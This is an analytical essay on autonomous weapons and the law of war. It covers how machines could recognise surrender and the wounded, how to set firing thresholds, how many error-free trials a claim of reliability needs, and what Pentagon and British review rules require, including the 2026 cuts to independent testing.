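Article 41 protects anybody who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol gives examples. Soldiers usually lay down their weapons and raise their hands, or stop firing, wave a white flag and come out of their shelter. An aircraft's crew can waggle its wings, and a ship's crew can lower its flag.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2015 that the signs of surrender vary between countries and military units, so recognising a surrender means recognising an intention. Heller replies that legal protection depends on what a soldier does. A soldier who secretly wants to give up but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target, while one who raises his hands is protected, even if the enemy suspects a trick, until he does something hostile, such as reaching for his weapon.

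Heller's reading fits the treaty's wording better. It simplifies the machine's task, but the task is still not easy, because the commentary describes how soldiers generally surrender and does not list every way to do so. Article 41 also protects people whom an attacker should recognise as out of the fight, whether or not he does. A commander therefore cannot excuse an attack merely by saying that the software had no category for that kind of surrender.

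Feigned surrender is a weaker objection to autonomous weapons than it seems. It has deceived human soldiers for centuries, and Heller points out that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation and could wait longer before firing. This is an advantage if waiting risks only a cheap drone, but not if the drone is protecting a platoon and a man with raised hands is walking towards the soldiers.

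Wood says that machines can reliably recognise raised hands and discarded weapons, and that some existing weapons already do. His evidence is two publications from 2015 that report claims that South Korean sentry guns could call on people to surrender and recognise several signs of surrender. He gives no error rates. Heller makes a similar claim about raised hands and cites an earlier paper by Wood.

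A sentry gun that shouts a warning also has an easier task than a drone that arrives unannounced, because the person knows something is watching and can turn towards it. Someone unaware of the drone has no reason to signal to it. A person may also surrender too late for the weapon to respond. If a munition dives at 50 m/s and its software makes the last check 100 m from the target, it will not detect a soldier who raises his hands in the two seconds before impact.

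Wounds are harder to judge than surrender because a wounded person may make no deliberate signal. The law protects someone who is unconscious or too badly hurt or ill to defend himself, provided he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. A wounded soldier who keeps firing is still a target. A soldier lying still behind an earth bank may be dying or taking cover, and a thermal camera would show a warm, motionless body in both cases.

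How much an attacker must notice depends on what he could reasonably have known. Wood says that infantry clearing a trench can see and hear the wounded, while the pilot of a fast aircraft mostly cannot, and the law does not hold the pilot to the same standard. He concludes that an autonomous weapon's sensors and distance from the fighting determine how much it has to recognise. By that reasoning, a small drone hovering 10 m above a trench should meet something close to the infantryman's standard, because it has a similar view.

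Some of the duty remains even when sensors are poor, because the Protocol also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood accepts that nearly every autonomous weapon will therefore need at least a minimal way of recognising people who are out of the fight. The alternative is to use the weapon in a way that avoids the problem, such as for a single strike after which it cannot attack the wounded.

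### An armed man behind a wall

Suppose a drone is tracking a man with a rifle. He ducks behind a chest-high wall, and when his head and shoulders reappear the rifle is out of sight. He may have dropped it to surrender, leaned it against the wall to bandage his leg, or put it down to pick up a grenade.

When an attacker loses sight of a man's rifle, whether the man is still a lawful target depends on his clothing. If he is in enemy uniform, he is a combatant even without a weapon, and the attacker may still target him until he clearly surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight. If he is in civilian clothes and was targeted only because he had been shooting, he may have stopped taking part in the fighting, and the attacker must treat him as a civilian if that is in doubt.

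Designers must also decide how long the tracker keeps the label "armed" after it last detects a rifle, and the law does not specify a period. If the label lasts ten seconds, the drone may attack a man who has thrown his rifle away. If the tracker deletes the label at once, any gunman can escape attack by lowering his rifle behind a wall.

Now suppose the man is in uniform and that, in this situation, 10 percent of such soldiers are surrendering. The wall hides the raised hands of 40 percent of those who surrender, and 2 percent of those still fighting raise their hands for some other reason. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that he is surrendering:

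| What the drone sees | Chance that he is surrendering |
|---|---|
| Raised hands above the wall | 77% |
| No raised hands above the wall | 4.3% |
| No raised hands after he steps into the open, where the camera misses only 5% | 0.6% |

A drone that fired as soon as it failed to see a man's hands would hit someone surrendering in about one attack in 23. Waiting for the man to step out would cut that to about one in 180, but it would also give him time to throw his grenade if he was still fighting. These figures are based on invented percentages, and a real weapon would need measured ones. To measure them, testers would have to film many people surrendering, hiding and bandaging themselves behind walls, and know what each person was doing.

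### Whether machines would do worse than soldiers

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argued in 2010 that knowing whom to kill in a war against fighters without uniforms requires an understanding of other people's intentions that machines lack. Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012) with a hypothetical scene. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. A soldier could recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

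Heller answers that much of the scene can be understood by recognising objects and words. Software might tell a toy gun from a real one, or understand the mother's shouts in a language the soldier does not speak. But he concedes that if the guns look real and she says nothing as clear as "toy" or "play", a person would be better at recognising that the children are playing a game. This concession matters because the scene would then look the same as an attack and differ only in meaning.

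His main reply is that the critics compare machines with an ideal soldier. He changes the scene so that a battle is going on, the children are 15 years old, and the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. Such a soldier could easily misread the mother's face or pull the trigger by reflex.

Several laboratory experiments that Heller describes support him:

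- Correll and colleagues asked participants to decide quickly whether to shoot men who held either guns or harmless objects such as phones. They mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well in both groups but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man, so in effect they had lowered their firing threshold.
- Fleming and colleagues ran a similar test with American military cadets. The cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.
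- Witt and Brockmole found that students holding a gun were more likely to think that other people were holding guns than students holding a ball.

These are good reasons to doubt that soldiers judge strangers accurately under pressure, but none of the three experiments tested a machine on the same task. Heller's figures for machines come from other tasks, involving the shopping photographs and a security product that reportedly recognises certain types of weapon with nearly 95 percent certainty. He gives no false alarm rate for that product. His claim that machines do better than soldiers is therefore a prediction, and he partly presents it as one when he writes that it is only a matter of time.

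A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same scenes and time limit, and count attacks on protected people separately from missed targets. To reflect combat, the soldiers would have to be tired and frightened, and the software would have to cope with smoke, mud and partial views. Neither Heller's experiments nor Wood's sentry guns come close to meeting these conditions, so they cannot establish whether soldiers or software make fewer mistakes about who is surrendering, wounded or taking part in combat.

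Some human errors would also persist under automation. Heller borrows a hypothetical case from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a commander hears that three enemy officials are travelling in a white Jeep with a black roof. A drone destroys a matching Jeep and kills civilians, because most cars in the area fit the description. A weapon that used the description as its target profile would make the same mistake, and could repeat it with every matching car.

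### Wood's command centre

Wood thinks the critics misunderstand what the law requires. He argues that distinction governs how people use weapons, and that a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either. In his example, five to ten civilians work among the military staff of an enemy command centre in a city. The attacker has a bomb that would kill everybody inside and a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone would kill the soldiers, and also three to five of the civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

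Wood argues that if the command centre is important enough to justify the bomb, the law requires the attacker to use the drone, since attackers must choose feasible means that minimise civilian harm. One objection is that the drone selects the cleaner as a target, while the bomb kills her because she is near one. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and cannot attack anybody. In Wood's view, the person who launches it attacks the command centre, and the cleaner's death is incidental with either weapon.

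This depends on what counts as the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object that force will hit. On his view, somebody should have verified the drone's choice of the cleaner. Wood treats the building as the target for the whole mission, which allows an attacker to count known recognition errors as incidental harm. Sari's reading seems closer to the purpose of verification, because otherwise almost any mistake inside a large enough target could count as incidental harm. The legal dispute matters less for measuring discrimination, since each shot at a cleaner is a false engagement either way.

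Wood is still right that the alternative matters. If the only other option is a bomb that kills ten civilians, a drone that kills four is an improvement. But his argument depends on the commander knowing roughly how many civilians the drone will mistake for soldiers. It also leaves out options other than the two weapons, such as waiting until the cleaners have gone home, which might be better than either.

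### Who verifies the target

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking it. The rule also binds states as customary law. Sari divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on that kind of target, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one that was checked.

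For some weapons, people can do much of this beforehand. With the Harpy, for example, they decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile the library of signals and set how certain a match must be. The munition then only has to find and confirm a particular radar.

Sari rejects the ICRC's view that people must judge every possible strike before activation, because they cannot finish verifying a target that the weapon has not yet found. He argues that if machines may never make any part of a legal assessment, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC itself does not believe. He concludes that a machine may perform all four tasks if it can do them well enough. But people must take part where they could feasibly verify a target more reliably, unless the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the added protection.

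Sari's objection is convincing for radars, but it also shows why people are difficult targets. Recognising a hostile air-defence radar settles most of the legal question, but no visible category does the same for people. "Man with a rifle" includes civilians, and "soldier in enemy uniform" includes soldiers who are surrendering. The machine would have to make the legal decision as well as find the target. Sari warns that a system's reliability depends on how closely the features it has learned match those that matter legally.

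The ICRC argues for banning autonomous weapons that target people partly because a person's status and protection can change quickly before a strike. A commander who activates such a weapon would have to foresee who might surrender, be wounded or stop fighting anywhere in the area for as long as the weapon is active. The commander can foresee such changes much more easily for a missile or a warship than for the people in a village.

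The law does not specify exactly how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial", while Norway requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The ICRC's commentary calls for more information even when doubt is slight. Sari thinks no fixed level can be right, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the risk from a mistake.

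These differences would have large effects in software. A weapon that attacked whenever the probability that a target was lawful exceeded 50 percent could satisfy the Norwegian wording and still be wrong in almost half of its least certain attacks. Sari argues that a machine respects the presumption of civilian status if it holds fire when its confidence is below a suitable level. That works only if its confidence scores match real probabilities where the weapon is used. As with vehicles, ordinary training does not guarantee this.

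### Attacking only objects

Restricting the weapon to attacking objects removes much of the difficulty. A weapon that attacks tanks does not need to check each crew member's uniform, because the tank is a military objective and those inside are normally combatants.

The restriction helps less when armies use civilian objects. Wood mentions that Russia and Ukraine, both short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, mount assaults and evacuate the wounded. The same van may therefore carry ammunition on one trip and casualties on the next. The ICRC considers generalised target profiles badly suited to objects that become military objectives only through their use, because recognising that use depends on subtle details of the situation.

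Even when the target is a genuine tank, its crew may climb out and surrender, and wounded soldiers may be lying beside it. Wood regards these problems as solvable but gives no solution whose performance has been measured. A simple rule against firing when people are visible would protect the wounded, but it would also prevent attacks on any tank whose commander had his head out of the hatch. A more useful rule would require the weapon to distinguish the crew from everybody else, which is the task the restriction was meant to avoid.

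The law also forbids attacks that would cause nearby civilians excessive harm compared with the military advantage. Sari points out that nobody can assess whether the harm would be excessive until the weapon has found a specific target. The weapon could then send its information to a person, make the assessment itself or break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Breaking off requires the least judgement, but it works only if the weapon detects the civilians.

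Suppose four civilians are near a tank. Each has an even chance of being indoors, and the camera detects 90 percent of people outside and nobody inside. If the civilians move independently, the camera misses all four about 9 percent of the time. If they are a family who stay together, it misses all four about half the time, because half the time they are all indoors.

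## Setting the firing threshold and testing the error rate

A camera can show an empty street and miss the people in the house next to it. No sensor removes that kind of doubt, so somebody has to decide how sure the weapon must be before it fires. A short formula gives this threshold once people have assigned numbers to the benefit of hitting an enemy and the harm of hitting anyone else. Checking that the weapon's errors are as rare as its makers claim is much harder. To show that it attacks no more than one protected object in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, under conditions that resemble the war.

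### How sure the weapon must be

Let p be the probability that an object is a lawful enemy target. Let B be the value of a correct attack compared with holding fire, and C the cost of a false engagement in the same units. Firing gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average only if

pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

If the harm of a false engagement (C) equals the benefit of a correct attack (B), the firing threshold is 50 percent. If C is 99 times B, the threshold is 99B / 100B, or 99 percent. Raising C to 999 times B raises the threshold by only 0.9 points, to 99.9 percent, but firing then requires evidence about ten times as strong.

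A single cost is often too crude, because hitting a bus is worse than hitting an empty truck. With separate costs for friendly and civilian objects, the weapon should fire only if

P(enemy) × B > P(friendly) × C(friendly) + P(civilian) × C(civilian)

Let B be the benefit of hitting an enemy, and suppose the harm is 10B for hitting a friendly truck and 50B for hitting a civilian bus. If an object is 96 percent likely to be an enemy, 3 percent a friendly truck and 1 percent a bus, the expected benefit of firing is 0.96B and the expected harm is 0.8B, so the weapon fires. If the remaining 4 percent is instead split evenly between truck and bus, the expected harm rises to 1.2B and the weapon holds fire. A threshold based only on the probability of an enemy would treat the two objects alike.

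The formula also applies only if the weapon must fire now or never. Suppose C is 9B, so that the threshold is 90 percent, and an object is 95 percent likely to be an enemy. Firing gains 0.95B − 0.05 × 9B = 0.5B on average. If waiting ten seconds would settle what the object is but let one enemy in five escape, waiting gains 0.95 × 0.8B = 0.76B on average, so it is better to wait even though the probability is above the threshold.

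The weapon's confidence score can be used as p only if it is calibrated for the place where the weapon operates. The formula also does not determine whether an attack is lawful. A commander who set B high enough could push the threshold below 50 percent, and the weapon would then sometimes fire at people who were more likely to be civilians than fighters.

People also disagree about B and C. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues borrow a framework from climate policy that separates the likelihood and severity of a risk from the amount of risk a community is willing to take. They want a forum of many interested parties to set the tolerable level, though they concede that it is hard to say who belongs to the community when the weapons cross borders. There is a good reason to include many parties, since the civilians who would bear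 most of C have no part in designing the weapon. But no such forum exists, and armies are already buying these weapons. In the meantime, an evaluator can ask the buyer to write down the ratio of C to B before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust it later to suit the results.

Blanchard and colleagues add a third factor, the strength of the knowledge behind a probability. A 99 percent figure from thousands of field trials is more trustworthy than the same figure from a simulation.

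### What a missed attacker costs

B includes the harm that a missed enemy would have done, which is why defensive weapons can accept lower thresholds. Suppose a ship's gun detects a fast object closing on the ship. If the object is a missile and the gun holds fire, 40 sailors will die on average. The gun stops 80 percent of the missiles it fires at, so B is 32 lives. The table shows the threshold for different mistakes, assuming that the gun destroys any aircraft it fires at and that every life counts equally:

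| What the object might be instead of a missile | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly drone with nobody aboard | 0 lives | Close to 0% |
| Friendly jet with a crew of 2 | 2 lives | 6% |
| Airliner with 150 people aboard | 150 lives | 82% |

A crew that waited for 90 percent certainty instead of using the 6 percent threshold would lose far more sailors to missiles than it saved pilots. Waiting also leaves less time to respond. A missile that flies at 300 m/s and first appears 9 km away arrives in 30 seconds, so a second look that takes ten seconds uses a third of that time.

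The airliner row shows how much the choice of threshold depends on the surroundings. A low threshold can be reasonable for a gun in a war zone that civil aviation has left, but unacceptable near an airport.

B also depends on what the gun protects. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they defend crewed ships and staffed bases, and also when they defend drones and uncrewed vessels. If nobody is aboard, failing to stop an attacker kills nobody, so B counted in lives is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 100 percent against anything that might have a crew. A navy will also put some value on the vessel, which lowers the threshold a little. Even so, the argument for firing on weak evidence mostly disappears, and the exemption for uncrewed vessels is harder to justify than the one for crewed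 ships.

### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a weapon searches an area that contains 1,000 objects and attacks 95 percent of the enemy objects, 2 percent of the friendly ones and 1 percent of the civilian ones.

| Class | Objects | Share attacked | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Friendly | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |
| Civilian | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| **All** | **1,000** | | **29.6** |

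Of the 29.6 expected attacks, 10.6 are false engagements, or 36 percent. Civilian objects account for 9 of the 10.6. The weapon is half as likely to mistake a civilian object for a target as it is a friendly vehicle, but there are far more civilian objects. A perfect transponder on every friendly vehicle would remove only the other 1.6 false engagements, leaving 9 among 28 attacks, or 32 percent.

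If most of the enemy withdraws and civilian objects take their place, the false engagements stay almost constant while the correct attacks disappear:

| Enemy objects among 1,000 | Correct attacks | False engagements | Share of attacks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 10.6 | 36% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 10.75 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 10.8 | 92% |

The base rate also determines how strong the evidence must be to reach a given threshold. A probability of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1. With 20 enemies among 1,000 objects, the odds that an object is an enemy before any sensor data are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The sensor data must therefore be 99 × 49 = 4,851 times as likely to come from an enemy as from something else. The weapon in the example attacks 95 percent of enemies and about 1.08 percent of everything else, a ratio of only 88. To make 99 percent of its attacks correct, its designers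 would have to cut the false engagement rate about 55-fold, to 0.02 percent, without missing any more enemies. With only 5 enemies present, the required ratio rises to 19,701.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

A manufacturer may claim that its weapon attacks no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. Suppose testers show it n civilian vehicles and it attacks none of them. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the rate at which a clean run would be only 5 percent likely:

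(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system makes no errors in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. A run of 300 trials without an error is therefore consistent with an error rate as high as 1 percent. A claim of 1 error in 1,000 needs about 3,000 error-free trials, and the 0.02 percent rate in the worked example needs about 15,000.

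A single error does not rule out the claim, but supporting it then takes more trials. With one error the bound is about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 4,700 trials. With two errors they need about 6,300.

Three misuses of the rule are common enough to check for:

- **Counting the wrong trials.** Only objects that the weapon should spare count towards a limit on false engagements. If a test had 3,000 objects but only 30 were wounded soldiers, a clean result would leave an upper bound of about 10 percent for the wounded.
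- **Repeating the test until it succeeds.** A weapon whose error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of a clean run of 3,000. If the developer may try five times and report the best attempt, the chance rises to 23 percent.
- **Adding up versions.** If engineers change the recognition software after 2,000 trials, the next 1,000 clean trials support a bound of 0.3 percent for the new version, because the first 2,000 tested something else.

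### Why the trials are not independent

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, but field trials tend to share weather, terrain and vehicles. Filming one truck for two minutes at 25 frames per second produces 3,000 images, but they provide little information about any other truck.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If trials come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of r, then n trials are worth only about

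n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 passes at each of 30 sites. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth 3,000 / 10.9, or about 275, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. If every pass at a site always gives the same result, there are really only 30 trials and the bound is about 10 percent. More sites would help much more than more passes.

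Even with the correction, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the sample. If all 30 sites were dry grassland in July, no number of passes would bound the error rate in snow.

Software also makes failures correlated across weapons. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that weapons of the same type share their faults, so many could fail at once and attack friendly forces on a large scale. He measures the danger by the damage a weapon can do from the time it starts to fail until a person corrects it. In the worst case, the weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

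An average error rate does not show this danger. Suppose each of 500 identical drones meets one friendly truck a day and attacks 1 truck in 1,000, so that together they make one false engagement every two days on average. If the errors are independent, four or more will occur on the same day about once every 570 days. Suppose instead that the software is perfect except that it mistakes a certain camouflage net for an enemy's, and that all the trucks carry this net on one day in 1,000. The average is the same, but the drones attack no trucks for 999 days and 500 trucks on the remaining day. Testers who never used that net could run 3,000 error-free trials and still not know about the fault.

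Soldiers share mistakes too, for instance when a whole unit receives the same wrong grid reference. But each crew looks at the scene for itself, and one may notice something odd, as the Reaper commander did when two supposed insurgents started doing push-ups. Shared software has the advantage that engineers who find a fault in one drone can correct it in all of them, but this helps only if somebody notices the first error and can stop the other drones in time. Scharre based his warning on how complex systems fail, not on a count of such accidents, because in his view autonomous weapons generally did not yet exist when he wrote. His warning is still a strong reason to ask how bad the worst single day could be, as well as the average day.

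### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and that it keeps failures to acceptable levels. It sets no maximum false engagement rate or number of trials. Instead, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. That flexibility makes sense for a document that covers both ship guns and drones, but it means a weapon can comply without outsiders knowing how often it errs.

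The testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and check that any AI is robust. If a weapon is changed after its first operational tests, it must be tested again to confirm that the changes have not weakened critical safety features. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

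Weapons outside the exemptions need a senior review as well, in two stages:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| **Testing** | A plan for realistic tests, as strict as the consequences of an error demand | Results of those tests, and proof that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
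| **Risk to others** | A design and intended use that account for risks to non-targets | A system for monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |
| **Law** | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The directive requires a new review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A move from desert to forest could therefore require a new review, which fits the evidence on domain shift well. The directive does not define how large the difference must be.

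The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate rules on testing and legal review, so a weapon exempted from the senior review should still have undergone both.

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Human Rights Watch said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Nobody could therefore judge from experience how strict the reviewers would be. The lack of required reviews doesn't show that unsafe weapons escaped scrutiny, because the weapons in service may all have been semi-autonomous or exempt.

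### The 2026 revision and the cuts to the test office

A June 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so anyone relying on the 2023 rules should first check the department's directives website. The memorandum also ordered yearly reviews of the directive and standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI, with the methods due for internal review by early October. Common methods could matter more than the directive's wording because they would let an evaluator compare weapons from different makers.

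Opinions differ on where the revision will lead. A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw much more continuity than change and that the Pentagon had announced an update before the order. The memorandum supports both readings, since it calls for rapid deployment and rigorous testing.

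The Pentagon's capacity to check tests independently has shrunk in the meantime. The operational test office, DOT&E, has to evaluate whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the directive's standards. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he considered some of its work redundant and a brake on getting weapons to the troops. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the numbers from an audit by GAO, the congressional audit office:

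| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered; back to 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |

In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects in the Pentagon's fast-track process for fielding new equipment. The audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes its warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO does not identify a weapon that reached the troops with a fault because of the cuts. The services must still test their weapons, but checks by people outside the service that wants the weapon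 have weakened.

Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the office has also taken its public reports off its website, so readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said this was because foreign adversaries could use AI to compile American weaknesses from them. The concern is valid, since a report on what confuses a weapon also helps an enemy confuse it. But outsiders lose an important source of test data. The public results of the Mode 5 identification test, including the weak points of Patriot and Aegis, came from this office.

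Monitoring after deployment may also be inconsistent. GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including software that identifies targets. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

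Two other changes from September 2026 affect testing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes new rules for approving weapons that shoot down or disable drones:

- Lawyers should finish their review within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
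- If tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials will grant interim approval while the paperwork continues.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

Counting delay as a risk follows the same logic as the threshold formula, because troops also die when they have no defence against drones. The rule against repeated reviews is sound for a fault in the electronics, which stays in the weapon wherever it is used. The rule is weaker for recognition errors, because the same system, used the same way, may perform worse at a base with different birds, aircraft and weather. Reviewers should therefore treat a new location as a material change.

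The other change is Project Agincourt, a plan for a military command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment together. Testers who work beside the users may learn about problems sooner. But they would also belong to an organisation whose purpose is to field the weapons, which makes an outside check more valuable.

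### How Britain reviews new weapons

Britain relies mainly on a legal review and has no counterpart to the American review by named senior officials. It is a party to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence carry out the review as the purchase proceeds, and the ministry does not normally publish their advice. The United States has not ratified the Protocol and conducts its legal reviews under its own policy.

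Article 36 is stricter than the American senior review because it has no exception for urgent need, but it is also narrower because a legal review does not by itself produce error rates. A lawyer's conclusion that a weapon is lawful in open desert and unlawful in a town depends on those rates. If the engineers give the lawyers a single accuracy figure from a test range, the review can be no more reliable than that figure. Neither country publishes the false engagement rate at which it would reject a weapon.

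### The evaluator's choices

Many weaknesses in a test are cheapest to fix before anyone has built the weapon. In a separate report, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans how to buy a weapon, and test in repeated rounds with user input. The evaluator's first task at the planning stage is to write down the highest acceptable false engagement rate for each class, the conditions in which it should hold, and the firing threshold. If the threshold in the final report differs from the one in the plan, somebody may have chosen it after seeing the results.

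The test sites should cover the ground, seasons and weather in which commanders intend to use the weapon, and developers must not have trained the recognition software on images from those sites. Shaya's radar experiments showed how much a network can learn from the ground around a vehicle. It is therefore a bad sign if the training and test images come from the same range. Suitable sites are scarce, and DOT&E has acknowledged gaps in its ability to test long-range, networked attacks on open-air ranges. Simulation can fill some of these gaps if testers first compare its results with real trials at a few of the simulated sites.

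The evaluator then needs an opposing force, people who play the enemy. They should be independent of the developer and free to change their methods when something works. They can set out decoys, switch off radars, drive captured vehicles and mix with traffic. The test has gone wrong if they follow a script that the developer has read, or if the weapon's results do not get worse at all when they start to adapt, which usually means that they did not try very hard.

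Choosing the mix of friendly forces and civilians takes the most planning. It is better to test many objects of each class, including people who surrender, and then multiply each measured error rate by the number of such objects the weapon is likely to meet. If the mix matched the battlefield, with 20 enemies for every 900 civilians, for example, testers would learn little about missed targets and might have no wounded people in the test at all. Testers can record the decision to fire without loading the weapon, so nobody needs to be in danger.

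If the weapon in the worked example attacks none of 3,000 friendly and 3,000 civilian objects in testing, the upper bound on its false attack rate is 0.1 percent for each class. That allows up to 0.08 attacks on the 80 friendly objects and 0.9 on the 900 civilian ones. With 19 correct attacks, about 5 percent of all attacks could still be false, so 6,000 trials without a false attack would not support a claim that 99 percent of attacks are correct. The clearest sign of a poor mix of test objects is a report that gives a single accuracy figure for all classes.

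The last choice, how to retest after updates, is the easiest to neglect. Directive 3000.09 calls for engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly and for each change to be tested, and the two aims conflict. Project Maven's software was updated more than fifty times in ten months. A weapon updated that often would need over 150,000 trials at 3,000 per update. Testers can reduce the number of field trials by running the old and new versions on the same recorded sensor data, examining every object for which the decision changed, and then repeating a smaller set of trials in the field. Recordings can't replace field trials entirely because they don't show how the weapon would have moved, or how an enemy would have reacted, after a different decision.

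Comparing the version number in the test report with the one on the weapon often reveals that the weapon was not retested after a change. Even when the numbers match, the report may be out of date if the enemy has changed vehicles or tactics since the test. A weapon that performs well on the range may also fail in war, as the Patriot did when it shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

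## Limiting where, when and at what the weapon may fire

Even a well-tested weapon will make mistakes in war. A commander can reduce their number by confining the weapon to a set area, period and type of target, keeping it away from friendly units, and letting a person stop it or call it back. Most of these limits protect friendly forces better than civilians, because an army knows roughly where its own units are.

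| Limit | Error it prevents | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bounded area** | Attacks on anything outside | Enemies outside escape | Navigation errors; people enter the area |
| **Time window** | Attacks based on old information | Some munitions expire unused | The scene changes sooner than expected |
| **Narrow target profile** | Attacks on other types of object | More missed targets | Friendly forces or civilians have the same type |
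| **Exclusion zones around friendly units** | Friendly fire | Enemies near friendly troops are safe | Troops move; reports are late or false |
| **Human veto** | Mistakes that a person notices in time | Staff, time and a radio link | Jamming, overload, too much trust in the machine |
| **Recall** | Attacks that have become wrong since launch | A radio link and a safe place to land | Jamming; too little time or battery power left |

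### Smaller areas and shorter missions

Suppose a weapon attacks a share f of the civilian vehicles it meets. If it examines every vehicle in its area and has enough ammunition, the expected number of attacks on civilian vehicles is

f × (D × A + R × T)

where D is the number of vehicles per square kilometre at the start, A is the area, R is the number of vehicles entering per minute, and T is the length of the mission in minutes. The table uses a false engagement rate of 1 percent and 10 vehicles per square kilometre. The larger area contains a road on which two more vehicles arrive every minute.

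| Area | Time | Civilian vehicles met | Expected false engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² with the road | 40 minutes | 120 | 1.2 |
| 4 km² with the road | 5 minutes | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 km² without the road | 40 minutes | 10 | 0.1 |

Leaving out the road helps more than shortening the mission, because most of the civilian vehicles arrive along it. But shrinking the area does not always make the weapon's attacks more accurate. If enemy and civilian vehicles are both spread evenly, a quarter of the area contains a quarter of each, and the share of attacks directed at civilian vehicles stays the same. To lower that share, the commander has to choose an area where enemies make up an unusually large share of the people and vehicles present, such as a trench line outside a village.

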